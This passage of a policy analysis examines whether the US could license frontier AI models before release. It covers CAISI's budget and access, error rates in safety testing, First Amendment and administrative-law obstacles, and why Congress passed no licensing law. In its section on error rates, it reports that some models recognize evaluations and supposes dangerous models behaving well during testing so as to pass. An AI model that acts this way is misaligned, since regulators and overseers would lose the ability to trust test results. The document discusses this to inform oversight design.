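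A captured licensing agency could harm competition more than a captured disclosure law, because only the agency could keep a rival off the market. It could also approve an unsafe model, and customers and courts might trust that approval. Weak disclosure rules would be harder to notice, since companies could comply fully and still reveal little. The government has not published the voluntary testing framework it reportedly completed in August 2026, so outsiders cannot check how much of it the companies wrote.

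## Could a government judge a model before release?

Even an agency free of industry capture would have to tell a dangerous model from a safe one before the public could use it. Skeptics of licensing often say that governments lack the capacity to do this, an objection that combines several problems. An agency may have too few experts and too little money, or it may not get enough access to the model. The tests may also be too poor to settle the question, however many people run them. Congress could appropriate more money and require access by law, but it cannot make the tests reliable by passing a law.

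### Staff and money

The US government's existing testers work at CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026, CAISI's full name had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each expert costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

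ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI), which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The FDA's recent annual budget of about $7 billion is roughly 700 times CAISI's, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and many other products.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after only days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the center's senior officials would start answering to the White House.

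Some members of Congress want a larger center. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than the British budget, and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

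The funding a licensing agency needed would depend on how many models it had to review. *Certified Safe* expected the number to stay small because training a frontier model is so expensive. Guha and colleagues doubted that because researchers publish their methods, training software is free, and small models keep catching up with large ones. Frequent license renewals would add to the work.

The pace of releases has made the problem worse. In 2026 leading developers sometimes released new models only weeks apart. If a company submitted one every three weeks and each review took 90 days, the agency would have about four of that company's models under review at any time.

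Drug reviews take much longer than 90 days. Guha and colleagues cite a median of 2.8 years for drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. An AI developer that waited 10 months for approval might find its model several versions out of date.

### Access to the model

CAISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

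NIST did not say how long those evaluations took, how many people worked on them or what they found, so it is hard to judge how thorough they were. The total may include assessments of models already on the market. If all the evaluations took place after August 2024, the center completed about two a month, which suggests that many were narrower than the human trials and repeated experiments that *Certified Safe* describes. CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

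The center has good access in some respects. Developers often give it models with reduced or disabled safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past those safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

But CAISI can't compel a developer to take part. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quoted Gary McGraw, who heads the nonprofit Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. His group had identified 23 security risks inside large language models, where only the vendors can manage them. He wanted regulators to look inside the models and check, and he feared that the government would leave the vendors to police themselves.

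A license would largely solve the problem of developers refusing access, because they could not lawfully release a model without granting it. The main exception is developers outside the country. Guha and colleagues expect demand for AI to encourage foreign companies to evade a burdensome licensing law, and an agency cannot test a model that a company does not submit.

### Is a model like a drug?

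In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models posing security risks should be released after they have been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug." The comparison is appealing because the FDA requires the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe, so the agency can refuse approval even when it knows less than the company. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, rejected the application for thalidomide without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. It was later found to cause birth defects.

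A government can judge a model before release only if the applicant can run an experiment that would reveal the danger. A drug company tests a fixed substance, at a stated dose, on patients who resemble its future customers. Guha and colleagues point out that standards set before a product goes on sale work best when they reflect how people will use it, as car crash tests do. That is hard for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all its uses in advance.

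Trial participants also poorly represent the people who would cause harm. If 3,000 ordinary users try a chatbot for a month and none of them builds a weapon, that is very weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with it. Testers have to imitate the attacker, and they cannot know whether they have thought of everything the attacker would.

*Certified Safe* prefers the comparison with aviation, noting that American commercial airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That record leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people after the FAA had certified the design. The FAA could write precise requirements because engineers had spent decades investigating why aircraft crash. AI regulators have no comparable history of accidents to learn from.

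By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, including 221 in 2023. Most such devices do one job, such as reading a type of scan, so the agency can compare their answers with the correct ones. Even so, Guha and colleagues observe, a system that works in one hospital may do worse with different patients.

Testers should also measure how much a model adds to what people could already find. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone could make them. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. Models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to current ones, but comparing a model with existing sources is still a sound method.

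### Are the alternatives any easier?

Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and found serious problems with all four.

| Regime | Technical problem | Problem for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The law may demand information that nobody can collect | Staff need expertise to choose what to ask for and to verify it |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not match the risk | Too many filings, evasion, and poor coordination between agencies |
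| Licensing | Standards are hard to write without knowing a model's use | Staff must approve, monitor and revoke licenses |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent of the companies they examine |

Disclosure therefore still requires experts, since somebody has to notice when a company's published test results are misleading. An official who misreads a disclosure can correct the mistake later while the product stays on sale, but one who misjudges a license application has kept a safe product off the market or approved a dangerous one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter article about the same research, warned that setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years.

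### Testing 200 models

Suppose that developers submit 200 models and major updates in one year, and that 10 of them are dangerous enough to keep off the market. The agency's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and clears 90 percent of the safe ones. (These figures are invented, as are all the others in this example.)

| | Test flags it | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
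| Safe | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Of the 27 models the test flags, 19 are safe. About 70 percent of its alarms are therefore false, even though the test sounds accurate, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. The test is still useful, because a model it clears has about a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 5 percent for an untested model.

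If the agency holds back every flagged model, it prevents 8 dangerous releases and causes 19 needless delays. This policy is worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than about 2.4 times (19 ÷ 8) as much harm as a needless delay. If a needless delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million, a dangerous release would have to do more than about $119 million in harm.

Suppose the agency instead set a stricter pass mark that caught 9 of the 10 dangerous models but cleared only 70 percent of the safe ones, wrongly flagging 57. It would stop one more dangerous model and delay 38 more safe ones. At $50 million per delay, the stricter mark makes sense only if a dangerous release would do more than $1.9 billion of harm. The stricter mark would be easy to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that sometimes gives bad financial advice. An agency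 would therefore need different pass marks for different dangers.

Passing the original test is not sufficient either if a dangerous release would do enough harm. The 173 cleared models include 171 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones. If a dangerous release would do more than about $4.3 billion in harm, or 85.5 times the cost of a delay, the agency would do better to hold back all 173 until it had a better test. This is awkward for supporters of licensing who worry mainly about catastrophes, because with a weak test their reasoning could lead to something close to a ban. The calculation assumes that holding back a model prevents the harm, which would not be true if an equally dangerous one was already available elsewhere.

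The agency would probably examine flagged models more closely before refusing any. Suppose the first test takes 5 weeks of one person's time and the closer examination takes 30. Testing all 200 models and re-examining 27 would take 1,810 weeks of work, or a year's work for about 40 people working 45 weeks each. Employing them at the salaries assumed earlier would use CAISI's whole budget, and nearly half their time would go to re-examining flagged models, most of them safe.

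### Why nobody knows the real error rates

A medical researcher can measure how often a test misses a disease by using it on patients known to have the disease. AI testers have few known dangerous models, so they cannot measure their tests' miss rate with much confidence. They could train a hidden harmful ability into some models and see whether colleagues find it, but a test that finds planted abilities may still miss those that arise by accident.

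Models can also behave differently during a test. In 2026 some frontier models showed signs of recognizing when they were being evaluated. In the example, suppose that 3 of the 8 dangerous models that would have failed recognize the test, behave well, and pass. The agency would catch only 5 dangerous models and miss 5. A cleared model's chance of being dangerous would more than double, to about 2.8 percent, and the agency would still cause 19 needless delays.

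This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it will deceive its operator, and less for tests of ability, provided the model performs as well as it can. Testers can make tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, but neither method is guaranteed to show how it will behave with real users.

Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the nonprofit OWASP, told Goldman that testing encourages developers to make models more resilient and exposes obvious weaknesses. But he expected models to remain fragile however much anyone tested them, and advised companies to design their systems as if the model could fail. A hospital, for example, could let a model suggest prescriptions but not issue them. A licensing agency could make such limits a condition of approval, so that it would depend less on the test being right.

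### Borrowed experts and fees

Advocates of stronger oversight have suggested several ways around the government's staff shortage, including using evaluators from outside the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the cybersecurity benchmarks that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The centers already have technical staff and secure facilities, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time and cost, according to the paper.

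A licensing agency could use the same centers. This would give the agency some protection from industry pressure but less from White House pressure, since the government is the centers' main customer.

Private companies can also help governments test models. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A shared benchmark saves each agency from writing its own, but a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them.

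It also matters who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks CAISI's evaluations, though the public can no longer read new ones. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them so that they would not have to please the developers.

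Fees could pay for much of this. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the agency would have the $100 million that Obernolte suggested. Congress first let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews in 1992, and reviews became much faster. But researchers cited by Guha and colleagues found that the FDA may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence.

Borrowing specialists from other agencies is quicker. The TRAINS group already brings outside experts into CAISI's tests, and the Romney bill would have required eight government bodies to lend staff. A biologist from another department could judge an experiment on pathogens well. But few departments can spare people who know how to train frontier models, and borrowed staff take what they have learned with them when they return to their own agencies.

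### Would a licensing law create the expertise?

Some supporters of licensing respond to the capacity objection by arguing that an agency develops expertise after it gets the power to approve products. Without that power, they think, the agency has little reason to hire a large staff of reviewers, and Congress has little reason to fund one. Guha and colleagues, who are otherwise doubtful about licensing, agree that the FDA gained relevant expertise by approving drugs, vaccines and AI devices. The FDA's powers also grew in stages, from the weak law of 1938 to the stronger one of 1962.

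A licensing duty would also require developers to design and pay for most of the experiments, as Kelsey's applicants did. The agency would need only enough expertise to find flaws in those experiments, which is still demanding but takes fewer people than testing every model from scratch.

Licensing would be riskiest in its early years, while the agency was inexperienced. *Position* (2024), a paper on the research and talent that AI governance needs, warns that gaps in technical tools and government expertise could make rules counterproductive. The agency might approve a dangerous model and give the model's customers false confidence. If the model had open weights, the agency could not undo the mistake.

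*Certified Safe* supports approval regulation, but its most urgent recommendations include developing better evaluation techniques and working out how to define when a model is ready for release. Guha and colleagues suggest piloting supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, before any licensing law takes effect. Officials would gain practice and could discover which tests were useless before any release depended on them. If the sandbox were voluntary, though, officials would see only the models that companies chose to submit.

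## Would a licensing law survive in American courts?

If an agency refused to license a model, the developer would probably sue. It could argue that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, or that the agency had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. No American court appears to have ruled on a license for AI models, so lawyers argue from older cases about encryption software, film censorship and printable guns.

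Mark (2025) concludes in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that a carefully drafted licensing law could survive in court. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team supervised the work, calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside the team's expertise. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, are among those who see government vetting of models as a threat to free expression.

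### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The export rules required a license, and the State Department refused to grant one for either the program or his paper about it.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. It held the licensing rules unlawful because they gave officials too much discretion and had too few procedural safeguards. The panel did not rule on object code, the version that a computer runs. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government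 settled before a new ruling (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion, but it is not binding.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But since code also makes computers do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit applied the same test and upheld a ban on posting software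 that unlocked DVDs.

The Third Circuit took a narrower view of First Amendment protection for code in February 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for printing guns to residents who lack a manufacturer's license, and a company that publishes such files sued. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection has to show that the regulated use of the code is expressive. The company's complaint did not contain enough facts to tell whether it was, so the court upheld its dismissal. The trial judge had not decided the question of prior restraint. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code.

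### Weights and outputs

People can read the source code for training a model, but the weights that training produces are billions of numbers. Rozenshtein compares weights to object code because they mainly tell a machine what to do and even an expert cannot read an idea in them. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights.

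The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the strongest case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model is data rather than instructions, and that the data represent a collection of speech that engineers carefully chose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained on MSNBC. He also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights, since nobody can read the marks on a CD-ROM without a machine.

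The CD comparison is imperfect because a disc reproduces what a person chose to record, while a general-purpose model can produce contradictory ideas that nobody chose. Paradis acknowledges the difference but doubts that it matters under existing law. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer would have to show how it used the weights to communicate. That would be easier to show for a model built to promote a political philosophy than for Larkfield's hypothetical Kestrel.

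There is even less law on outputs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot that her teenage son had talked to before his suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage," but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output (Free Speech Center). The ruling only denied a motion to dismiss, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes clear. The case later settled without a definitive answer, according to AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

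Users' right to receive information may be a developer's best argument, because it does not depend on whether a machine can speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The readers could win even if the foreign governments had no free-speech rights. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* applies the same reasoning to chatbots. Mark also finds this argument persuasive, and advises lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models strongly.

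### Film censors and park permits

A rule that makes people get official approval before they speak is a prior restraint. Courts presume such restraints are invalid but allow some licensing. The main case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore theater manager showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the procedure could suppress films without a prompt decision from a judge. It held that a censor must issue a license or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the law does not protect the film.

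If *Freedman* applied in full, it would rule out the strict deployment license in *Certified Safe* because that license puts the burden of proof on the developer. An agency still undecided on day 60 might have to approve Kestrel or ask a court to block its release. A license rewritten to comply with *Freedman* would work much like a blocking power with a deadline.

Mark concludes from *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral AI license would not need the *Freedman* safeguards. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events without requiring those safeguards, because the rules were content-neutral, meaning they did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Mark's conclusion slightly overstates the ruling, since the Court still required standards clear enough for a judge to review. Mark says approval regulation would have clear standards,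 but *Certified Safe* leaves them to be written.

It is also uncertain whether safety tests are content-neutral. Mark argues that they target dangerous conduct rather than opinions, and contrasts them with the censorship in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The *Lawfare* article makes a similar argument about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier model safety that the governor vetoed. It compares such rules to a ban on fires during a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. It concedes that a state would go too far if it rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards nobody could meet.

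But a test for weapons instructions has to examine the content of the model's text. Mark accepts that a court might therefore treat the test as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. This requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws meet that standard. Mark's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark thinks that the same reasoning could cover help with biological weapons, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

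*Holder* supports licensing less than Mark suggests. The case concerned help coordinated with particular groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. Offering a chatbot to the general public is very different from giving such coordinated help, though a rule limited to detailed weapons instructions would be closer to the law in *Holder*.

Cato's critics worry about how officials would use their discretion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects that an agency with the power to hold back models would use it to punish companies it dislikes, which is a particular danger for a product that people use to express themselves. Mark's argument does not fully answer this concern, because officials can apply a neutral rule selectively. Mark also acknowledges that safety training can accidentally shift a model's political slant.

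Still, deadlines, written standards and access to a judge are the usual remedies for selective enforcement, and Londoño wants some of them. He considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he thinks a system set up by Congress, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would be better than informal pressure from the White House. In comments on another 2026 bill, the Cato Institute suggested keeping developers' obligations content-neutral and limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. A license drafted that way would address much of the constitutional objection, though not Cato's objections to the policy.

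The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a different comparison, to the government's review of books by former national security officials. Even that narrow system has produced years of disputes over delays and limits on legitimate speech. Courts have upheld it, but largely because the officials agreed to it when they got access to secrets, and AI developers have made no such agreement.

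### A service, a download and a training run

The legal risk would depend on what the license controlled. If Kestrel runs only on Larkfield's computers, no weights change hands, and the main speech claim belongs to the users. Rozenshtein accepts that this claim could succeed. For example, the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the First Amendment does not protect the game's object code as such. Refusing Kestrel a license would deprive users of millions of lawful answers to prevent a few dangerous ones. Granting the license on condition that Larkfield block the dangerous answers would be easier to defend.

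A license to publish weights is closest to Bernstein's case, because a researcher would need permission to publish. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional. Rozenshtein replied that most users don't need the weights, because they run closed models or use models through the cloud. But a scientist studying how a model works internally does need them. The government also has its strongest reason to act before publication here, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. The law would be more likely to survive if it exempted research papers and training code, which are much easier to defend as expression.

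A development license has the weakest connection to speech. The Second Circuit has said that giving instructions to a computer is not speech in the constitutional sense, and a duty to protect a data center from theft has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Paradis would still object, because he wants strict scrutiny for any law aimed at a language model's size or composition. His objection seems stronger against a rule that keeps virology papers out of the training data than against a compute threshold. A development license might therefore be the easiest kind to defend under the First Amendment, even though it would involve officials most deeply in a company's research.

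### What Congress would have to write

An agency also needs legal authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to grant that authority clearly before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the industry away from coal. An agency that started licensing AI models under a general law would face the same objection.

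The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies. Nobody challenged the order in court while it was in force, but Mark doubts that the act could support a ban on releases. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, May 2026) discusses why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release. Londoño called the export controls that the administration used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 "questionable."

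A statute that expressly created a license would largely solve this problem, but courts might still have to decide what Congress meant by "safe." For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means.

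If Congress told an agency to license only "safe" models, and the agency refused Kestrel because it might put accountants out of work, a judge would decide whether "safe" covers jobs and could easily say no. The judge would defer much more to the agency if it refused Kestrel for failing the weapons test after fine-tuning. Even after *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact, provided the agency explains its reasoning and considers the evidence. The end of *Chevron* is therefore a bigger problem for a broad mandate than for a narrow one.

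Congress could expressly let the agency define safety. It would have to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has accepted very general ones, such as an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health." A list of specific dangers would be easier to defend in court, but the agency would have to return to Congress when a new danger appeared.

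Ordinary procedure would also be slow. By Mark's account, the White House may take 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. That adds up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies could take even longer. Mark puts this at up to 208 days, but that total omits the last 60-day review listed in the paper, which would bring it to 268. Mark wants Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process. An exemption would save months, but public comments expose weak standards before a developer can challenge them in court.

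Once the agency granted a license, the developer would probably have a legal interest in keeping it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process would then normally require the agency to give notice and hold a hearing before revoking the license, though in an emergency officials can often act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. Mark recommends that the law specify when a developer acquires a legal interest in its license.

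### Did legal doubt put legislators off?

Lawmakers heard constitutional objections. Critics of SB 1047 argued that it would censor model weights and outputs. Coleman (2026) warned Kentucky legislators in January 2026 that watermarks, risk assessments and notices could amount to compelled speech, an objection to disclosure rules rather than to licensing.

The public record contains little evidence that such doubts led Congress to reject licensing. At the 2023 hearings, the senators skeptical of a new agency talked about its funding, its expertise and the risk of capture. In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator. It Needs a Referee*, Liccardo (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, warned that excessive regulation would stunt American AI and help China.

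Legal caution would not clearly have favored disclosure laws over licensing. Lawfare has described California's transparency laws as an early test of how far the First Amendment lets a state make AI developers publish information. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was suing Colorado over an AI law that requires no license, arguing that the law would silence speech that conflicted with the state's viewpoint, according to the Cato Institute's *Colorado’s AI Law Hands Government Control Over Speech* (2026).

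## Why did Congress pass no licensing law?

Congress never held a floor vote on licensing frontier models, so the evidence of who opposed it and why comes from what senators, officials and companies said and did between September 2023 and December 2025. At first, senators from both parties wanted to do something about AI but could not agree on what. By 2025, the chairman of the committee that had received most of the relevant bills was warning that the United States could lose its lead over China if it required government approval, and the head of OpenAI agreed.

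### The Senate's forums and roadmap

On September 13, 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing on their framework, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, met privately with more than 20 technology executives, civil rights advocates and others. It was the first of nine meetings he called AI Insight Forums. More than 60 senators came, though Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) called immediate action unlikely and noted a looming budget deadlock. Schumer asked his guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. Some mentioned licensing and testing, but Schumer told reporters that "no consensus emerged yet," according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

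The companies disagreed about licensing. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, cite a person at the meeting who heard IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, oppose the licensing that other companies favored. The same person described broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, so senators would have found more agreement on testing than on licensing.

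Hawley, the leading Republican supporter of licensing, was not part of the group led by Schumer that went on to write the Senate's AI agenda. He also stayed away from Schumer's AI forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." The group's two Republicans were Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Young said he was taking part largely to make sure that Congress did not act more broadly than circumstances required.

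Schumer had hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within a year. Instead, after forums with more than 150 experts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer, Rounds, Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich) published a roadmap for the Senate's committees in May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony. The four senators wanted to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, but they were much less definite about frontier models. They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They did not recommend a license, and they asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation."

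Krishna commended the roadmap, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, still wanted licenses for the most advanced general-purpose systems. It warned that leaving the details to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to be effective.

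### Voluntary promises and mandatory reports

The White House acted faster than Congress. In July 2023, it secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including promises to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024.

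On October 30, 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing certain powerful models or intended to. Each company would have to report its training plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses.

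Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total capacity.

The reporting rules, like the later S.2938, set no passing mark. They also did not require a company to wait for a reply before release, so Larkfield could have reported Kestrel's test results and released the model anyway.

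Biden's order might have led to stronger rules. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, deployment and publication of models that could help make biological or other weapons. In July 2024, federal agencies said they had finished every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that day. He could do so without Congress because the reporting duties came from an executive order, not a new statute.

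### What Altman told the Senate in 2023 and 2025

At the May 2023 hearing, Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether the tools his company was creating should be licensed. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Graham then suggested that an agency should be able to take a license away and put a company out of business. Altman agreed: "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

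Sam Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race." The chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025) published a transcript in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*.

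Cruz's question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend anything "heavy-handed." Altman's explanation was mostly about access to training data, chips and infrastructure, and he did not mention the tests for dangerous abilities that he had proposed in 2023, so his answer does not prove he would have rejected a narrow license based on such tests. But his position had clearly changed a great deal since 2023, when he wanted a new agency to enforce safety standards. When Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

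Altman had also told senators in 2023 that licensing should apply to more powerful future systems, not to the models of the day. By that reasoning, the case for a license should have grown stronger as models improved. Asked in 2025 whether the industry could regulate itself, he said no, and that some policy was good. But he said that after learning more about how the world worked, he was "more afraid that it could go too far." He then said that people board an airplane without thinking to test its safety themselves. They can do so partly because the FAA has approved the design, so his example supports the kind of regulation he had just rejected.

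Microsoft's position had changed too. Brad Smith, who had endorsed the licensing framework in September 2023, now told Cruz that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements." Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he did not think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. The European Union's AI Act did not actually require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, but his remark shows how little support licensing had on that committee, even among Democrats. By September 2026, after the White House had changed its own approach, Altman was saying of a voluntary government review of OpenAI's Astra model, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

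Companies' written submissions to the government show a similar but less dramatic change. In June 2023, OpenAI told the Commerce Department that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested that developers register large training runs in advance, and Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. In March 2025, all three advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks, and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. None of the three asked for licensing in 2025, though only OpenAI had done so in 2023.

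### The dispute over state laws

In 2025, much of Congress's debate about AI was over whether states should be allowed to regulate it. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. Supporters tried again in the autumn, during negotiations over the annual defense bill, and failed. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that both parties criticized these attempts and some governors objected.

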